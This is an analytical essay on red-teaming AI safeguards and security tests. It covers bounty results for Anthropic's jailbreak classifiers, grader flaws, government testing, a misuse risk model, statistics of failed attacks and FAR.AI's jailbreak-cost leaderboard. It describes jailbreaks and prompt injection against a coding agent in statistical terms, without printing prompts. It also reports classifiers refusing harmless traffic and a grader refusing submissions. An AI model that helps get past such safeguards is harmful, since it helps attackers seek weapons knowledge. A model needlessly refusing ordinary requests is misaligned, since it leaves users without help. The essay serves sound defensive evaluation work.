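*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems, all tested through bounties. The newest begins with a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity that requires almost no extra computation. The probe screens all conversations and sends about 5.5 per cent of them to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together.

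A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Time the finders reported | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average, for the four that answered all eight questions | 0.073% |
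| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours, for the one that answered all eight | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average; none answered all eight | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours; it did not answer all eight | 0.050% |

These times are hard to compare, because the first two are for jailbreaks that got answers to every question and the others are for any high-risk jailbreak. They also leave out people who worked just as long and found nothing. For the newest system, one person found a high-risk jailbreak in 30 hours, but all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours and found only that one. The total is a better guide to how much work a developer must pay for to find a flaw, because the 30 hours covers only the attacker who succeeded.

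The newest system had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, but the counts are small, so this is weak evidence that it is stronger than the system with two classifiers in sequence. If the two were equally strong, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the jailbreaks were independent, there would be one or none almost half the time.

The rules of the bounty also changed partway through. For the last two systems, participants could send unlimited requests instead of drawing on an allowance. They received sample questions with the grading criteria, and the payments favoured universal jailbreaks more heavily. If removing the limit led people to send more requests, the number of jailbreaks per attempt could fall even if the safeguard had not improved.

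Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but a developer who relied on the bounty results alone would have thought the system stronger than it was.

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate for harmless requests fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But the drop is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the earlier design, which refused 0.073 per cent. The newest system also refuses slightly more harmless requests than the two before it. The reduction in computing power is clearer, since the newest system uses 3.5 per cent of what the rebuilt design needed.

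### Do partial jailbreaks matter?

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the private challenge asked for a universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues defend the goal with a simple model of a multi-step project. They assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step 60 per cent of the time and partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step of a ten-step project is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 per cent.

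The model is reasonable for a novice who depends on the AI for everything, but a trained chemist stuck on one step needs only one answer. Attackers can also look for missing answers elsewhere. The questions varied widely in difficulty. Even at half detail, only four reports answered the hardest one, while more than 30 answered the easiest. If attackers can't answer the easy questions by other means, a partial jailbreak could be very useful to them. Willison's objection is therefore strong against the general claim that the safeguard works, but weaker against the narrower claim that it would stop novices.

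### Graders and harmless questions

Anthropic used language models to grade the answers because no team of people could read hundreds of thousands of them. In the private challenge, the grader compared each answer with a list of points taken from the answers of an unprotected model. Participants could get a high score with very long answers, many of them full of largely irrelevant technical detail. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was the weakest part of their test, and that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggested.

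Graders can also make a safeguard look too strong. The grader in the public challenge, a version of Claude, refused to read about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent on the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26 per cent of all submissions. It also regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

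A detailed answer from a jailbroken model may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74.2 per cent right. When they used two jailbreaks that had beaten the earlier classifiers, the score fell to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. A novice might not notice the errors, so some jailbreaks may be less useful than they look. The large difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

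Anthropic couldn't give hundreds of strangers questions whose answers would help them make a weapon, so for the private challenge it chose questions whose answers would not be dangerous in themselves. But Sharma and colleagues also recommend using questions that a malicious person would need answered, and a public test can't fully do both. The substitute questions could be easier or harder to get past a classifier than the dangerous ones, and participants have no safe way to find out which.

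### What government testers could see

Governments have experts who can handle more dangerous material, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers access that the public doesn't have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work that began with consultations and grew into continuing tests, with access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development.

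OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute began testing its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The tests covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks for a user, and were meant to continue beyond any single launch. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the protections removed.

Testers can put the same question to the model with and without the safeguard to see whether the safeguard blocked a useful answer or the model couldn't produce one.

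Access to prototypes also lets testers find flaws in time to fix them. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent before its launch. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the engineers used the findings to make repairs before release. Red teams also found seven universal exploits, according to VentureBeat, which calls UK AISI's access to the agent's internal reasoning the "real breakthrough".

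Reading the model's reasoning can help testers work out why an attack failed and what to change. A real attacker normally couldn't do this, so a test that allows it is closer to the worst case than to realistic conditions. It is a good way to find weaknesses quickly, but an outsider would probably take longer than these testers to find them.

### From hours of effort to a claim about risk

Whether 30 or 100 hours of work deters an attacker depends on who the attacker is and what they hope to gain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use such measurements to estimate risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example covers a hypothetical developer and novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and spend at least two weeks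 on an attempt.

A developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how many answers each member gets and how long it takes. If the real system would have banned a member's account, the developer adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. Experts estimate how much time novices would be willing to spend and how likely they would be to succeed.

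Let $a$ be the number of attempts in a year and $D$ the expected damage from a successful one. Let $f(t)$ describe how long attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance that an attempt lasting time $t$ succeeds. The expected damage in a year is

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Safeguards lower $p(t)$ by making attackers take longer. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards adds $E(r)$ days, then

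$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

An attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, and some attackers will have given up by then. To find the risk the AI adds, the developer calculates $R$ for the protected model and subtracts $R$ for a world where the model is not available.

Suppose a harmful project needs 100 answers and a novice asks for five a day. Ten people try it each year. Six will give up after 30 days, three after 40 days and one after 60. A working day is eight hours.

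| Situation | Days spent on safeguards | Total days | People who get all 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Each answer takes two extra hours | 25 | 45 | 1 |
| Each person finds a universal jailbreak in 100 hours | 12.5 | 32.5 | 4 |
| Someone has published a universal jailbreak | 0 | 20 | 10 |

A universal jailbreak only has to be found once, and after someone publishes it, other attackers may be able to use it with no work of their own. The safeguard then gives no protection until the developer repairs it, even if the first attacker needed hundreds of hours to beat it.

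Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that the attempts are independent. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. A published jailbreak is difficult to account for because it helps many attackers at once and may encourage people who would not otherwise try. The developer would therefore need to allow for more attempts after a leak, as well as faster ones.

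They also assume that the developer will correct any dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether this is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example values, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, because novices needed time to finish their projects. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the argument fails for any harm that someone could do in a few days or with a few requests.

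The hypothetical developer keeps the red team working after release and lets it search the internet for jailbreaks, as attackers would. The developer also pays bounties for jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. The seller can still sell the same jailbreak to others, so the developer has to fix the flaw quickly. Payments could also encourage people to look for more jailbreaks to sell, which is a reason to keep the bounty more attractive than the black market.

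Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain values. Its results depend heavily on estimates of things no red team can measure, such as how many people will try and how long they will persist. Writing these estimates down is useful anyway, because an outsider can then change one and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### Testing after every change

AI developers replace their models often. In the published tests, Anthropic's classifiers protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the choice of model greatly affected their comparison of the first two systems, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. That argument is weaker for the newest system, whose probe reads the internal activity of a single model. A new model needs a new probe, and test results for the old probe may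 not apply to the new one.

A change to the surrounding software can also affect how well a safeguard works. One report in the private challenge seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but investigators traced its success to a fault in how Anthropic had connected the classifiers to the model. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend testing the complete system, not just its classifiers. They also warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may tune a safeguard to a limited set of cases.

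People need to attack the system again after any change to the model, the classifiers or the software that connects them, because rerunning known jailbreaks would not reveal new weaknesses.

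## How much does a passed or failed test prove?

A single successful attack proves that a control can be beaten, but a control may still be beatable after any number of failed attacks. A tester could try to get into a server room every day for a year and still miss a way in.

### Which claims a test can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that nothing can refute the claim that a system is insecure. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, which refutes the claim that a control is enough. But no observation can show that the system is secure, because that depends on everything that will ever happen to it. Years without a break-in may only mean that the right attacker hasn't come yet.

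The claim "you can't be secure without this control" also can't be refuted, because someone would have to show that a system without the control is secure, and nobody can show that any system is secure. Herley had used a six-character lower-case password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the usual advice against such passwords.

Security measures therefore tend to pile up, because each successful attack is a reason to add a control but a failed attack is never a reason to remove one. Herley cites a calculation of what it would take to follow the advice to have a different password for every account. Remembering 100 random passwords of moderate strength would be equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

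According to Herley, a claim about a control is testable if it states the conditions under which the control should make a difference. "A sufficiently motivated attacker will get past the badge desk" can't be tested, because after any failed attempt someone can object that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. A testable claim would be "Three testers with four weeks and no inside help will reach the server room", which is false if they don't reach it.

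A test can show that a control is useless if the testers also run their attacks with the control switched off and get the same result. Herley gives three reasons to be cautious about making such comparisons in ordinary use. The control may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference unless the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the attack may be so rare that it would take millions of users and several years to see any effect. A red team can deal with all three by starting beyond the first control, taking the harder route and staging the rare attack.

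### Three hundred failed attempts

Surgeons also have to interpret runs without a failure. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. Some series were so small that their results were compatible with a risk of 12 in 100, and even the largest was compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000.

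They used the "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley had described in 1983. If something has not happened in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of happening in any one trial is at most about $3/n$. To see why, let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ that would make such a run only 5 per cent likely:

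$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 attempts on a control all fail, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate is about 1 per cent per attempt. Even a rate that low may not be safe, because a real attacker can also make hundreds of attempts.

| True chance of success per attempt | Chance that the control passes a test of 300 attempts | Chance that an attacker gets through in 500 attempts |
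|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 99% |

A control that fails 0.5 per cent of the time has a better than one in five chance of stopping every attempt in a 300-attempt test, yet an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of getting past it. To be 95 per cent confident that such an attacker has no more than a 5 per cent chance of success, testers would need to make about 29,000 attempts and have them all fail. They can do that against software, but not against a badge desk staffed by three people.

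The upper limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that people who use it in later calculations to be cautious may make worse decisions. Suppose testers try one door 30 times and another 300 times, and never get through either. The upper limits are about 10 per cent and 1 per cent. An owner who treats these as estimates will replace the first door, though the only known difference is how many times the testers tried each one. The paper recommends combining the result with whatever else is known, such as how similar doors have performed.

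### Why the real position is worse

The rule of three needs independent trials and, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* adds, a constant probability. A red team's attempts seldom meet either condition. Three testers who make 300 attempts may have had 30 ideas and tried each ten times. If an idea that fails once always fails, they have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent.

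Repeated attempts at an attack can be far from independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for prompt injection against its model Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. A persistent attacker is therefore less likely to succeed than independence would imply, but a hundred failed attempts are also much weaker evidence that the system is secure than a hundred independent failures would be.

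The rule also assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. This is reasonable for a surgeon whose next patients are like the last, but attackers may use methods the testers never tried. FFmpeg, a program that handles video in most browsers and phones, contained a flaw that nobody noticed for 16 years. Anthropic says automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The repair came from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. After five million clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of less than one in a million. That limit may be correct for another run of the same tools, but it doesn't apply to someone who examines the code in a different way.

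Finally, an attacker who has succeeded once can often repeat the attack. If a control fails 0.5 per cent of the time, 500 independent attempts would succeed 2.5 times on average. If every attempt after the first success also works, the average is about 317 successes.

### Four ways to measure the result

Testers can report how often attacks succeeded, how long the first success took, what it cost, or how quickly the defenders noticed. Each measure supports a different kind of conclusion.

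| Measure | What it can support | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | A comparison of controls that faced the same attacks, with the same scoring | Comparing one try per goal with many tries per goal |
| Time to first success | A rough idea of how long a similar team would need | Leaving out the teams that never succeeded |
| Cost to the attacker | A judgement about who could afford the attack | Treating money spent without success as the price of success |
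| Time to detection | A judgement about whether defenders could act before the harm | Averaging only the intrusions that someone noticed |

**Success rate.** *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for one jailbreak and 31 per cent for another on the same model. The researchers tested the second jailbreak by generating one answer to each harmful request. For the first, they generated 392 answers to each request, used software to pick the most promising and scored only that one. With 392 tries, even a method that works 1 per cent of the time will produce at least one success for 98 per cent of requests.

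Chouldechova and colleagues then tried sending a model harmful requests with no jailbreak at all. They generated 50 answers to each request, with the randomness setting turned up, and got at least one harmful answer to 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88 per cent against the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition.

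The grader's mistakes also affect the rate. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected result is

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader judges 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. But the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. Grading errors also weaken a perfect score. If a grader misses half of the real successes, 300 attacks all recorded as failures give an upper limit on the success rate of about 2 per cent instead of 1.

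Perfect grading doesn't fix a test that asks for the wrong things. One published set of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities had an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

These problems matter less if a red team only wants to find out whether a weakness exists, since one genuine example is enough.

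The time to first success depends heavily on luck. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance, the first success takes 200 attempts on average, but half of attackers will succeed within about 138 and one in twenty within ten. One team getting in after three days is therefore weak evidence of how long the next team would need. Times from several teams are more useful, as long as the report includes the hours spent by teams that failed.

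In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, compared the safeguards of four leading models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while none was found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the cost for those two models as "above $14,200 and rising".

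A difference of that size is informative, and a price is easier than a percentage to compare with an attacker's means. But the $14,200 is a weaker limit than it sounds. Suppose that was the cost of all 1,500 attacks FAR.AI made on each model, and each attack cost the same. By the rule of three, the chance of success could still be as high as 0.2 per cent per attack. An attacker would then need an average of 500 attacks, costing about $4,700. Whenever a search finds nothing, the average cost of a success could be as little as a third of the amount spent, even if the attempts were independent.

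Time to detection measures the defenders more than the control. Suppose a red team gets into an office ten times, and the guards notice two of the intrusions after five minutes and miss the other eight. The average time to detection is five minutes if the report counts only the detected intrusions. The average also means little without the time the attacker needed. Five minutes is soon enough if the attacker needs half an hour to reach the server room, but too late if the attacker only wants a laptop by the door. The report should give both times for each attempt, because averages can hide fast attacks that succeed before anyone reacts.

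### How good were the testers?

All four measures depend on the red team. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 attacks assembled at random by software and another 500 designed with expert guidance. Against Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones produced 385. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231.

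The results for the weaker models also make the zeros for the stronger ones more credible, since they show that the same search can find easy jailbreaks, though not that it would find an unusual one. The accompanying standard sets out attacks a model should withstand. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as deliberately modest and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

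Nasr and colleagues note that human red-teamers are not all equally strong, so "experts tested it for a month" may describe very different tests. The testers' record of what they have broken and failed to break before is more useful than their job titles.

### What a failed test leaves open

A successful attack shows that the attack is possible. Herley quotes a textbook principle that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can", but points out that not everything that can happen does. For example, an attacker could steal a password by looking over its owner's shoulder, but guessing it may be much easier.

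A red team test mainly estimates the chance that an attack succeeds, but the expected harm also depends on how often people try and how much damage each success does. Suppose testers who pose as fire inspectors reach the server room 90 per cent of the time, and testers who slip in through the loading bay take a laptop 30 per cent of the time. If a real thief poses as an inspector once in ten years and would do £500,000 of damage in the server room, the expected loss is £45,000 a year. If thieves try the loading bay 20 times a year and each laptop costs £1,000, the expected loss is £6,000 a year.

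The false inspector is then the bigger problem. But if one turns up only once in a hundred years, the expected loss falls to £4,500 and the loading bay should come first. To choose between the two, the owner needs crime records and needs to know what is in the server room, and even then the frequency of a rare attack will be a guess. A cheap repair may be worth making without deciding which problem is bigger.

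### Results go out of date

A test result applies to a system at one point in time. Most owners realise that a new version needs a new test, but fewer allow for changes in what attackers can do.

*Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of code, and showed that it would keep information confidential under a stated policy. Four years later, an attack called Spectre used tiny differences in a processor's timing to work out secrets. The proof had not covered timing, so the guarantee no longer held in practice, although nobody had weakened seL4.

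In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a system known mainly for its security. People had been examining these programs for years. Their clean results may have been a fair guide to what attackers could do at the time, but they didn't show what an attacker with such a model could do.

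An expiry date alone is therefore a poor safeguard. Owners also need to decide which events would make them test again sooner, such as a software update, a new security contractor or the publication of a new kind of attack.

### Repairs that close one path

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) show in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* that blocking whatever the testers did, the easiest repair after a failed test, can achieve little. A tokenizer splits text into the pieces that a language model reads, and it learns those pieces from a collection of text. An attacker can sometimes work out from these pieces whether a particular set of documents was in the collection.

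One proposed defence randomised the order in which the tokenizer learned its pieces. This didn't remove the leak, because the information lay in which rare pieces the tokenizer had learned, not in their order. Removing the rare pieces weakened the original signal, but an attacker who knew about the repair could still get information from how words were then split. The study is a preprint on a narrow subject, but repairs to other controls can also block one attack and leave another open.

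Böhme argues that no security measure stays effective forever, and that each break should lead to two repairs, one to the system and one to the method that failed to find the flaw. Suppose a dismissed contractor gets past the badge desk because his name is still on the list. Deleting his name stops him, but to stop the next one, the owner must make sure that the personnel office reports every departure. To repair the test, the owner can have the payroll office supply the testers' list. Someone who knows about the repairs should then try to get around them.

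### What a test report should state

A reader can judge the conclusion of a test only if the report includes the following.

- The exact claim under test, including the attacker it refers to and what would have refuted it.
- The date, the version or configuration of the system, and any part the testers left out.
- The testers' skills and previous results, the hours and money they spent, and any information or access they received.
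- What the defenders knew about the test, and when they knew it.
- The rules that a real attacker could have ignored.
- The number of attempts, the number of different methods, and how many tries the testers allowed for each goal.
- The definition of success, who or what judged it, and how often that judge was wrong in each direction.
- The result of the same attacks with the control switched off, if the testers could safely try this.
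- For a test with no successes, the upper limit on the success rate and the reasons to doubt that the attempts were independent.
- For a test with successes, whether the testers could repeat them, what they could have damaged, and how much skill and money a copycat would need.
- The time each intrusion took and the time until someone noticed, with the unnoticed ones listed separately.
- Where any estimate of real attacks or losses came from, since the test itself can't supply it.
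- The repairs, who tried to get round them, and what happened.
- The date or events after which nobody should rely on the result.
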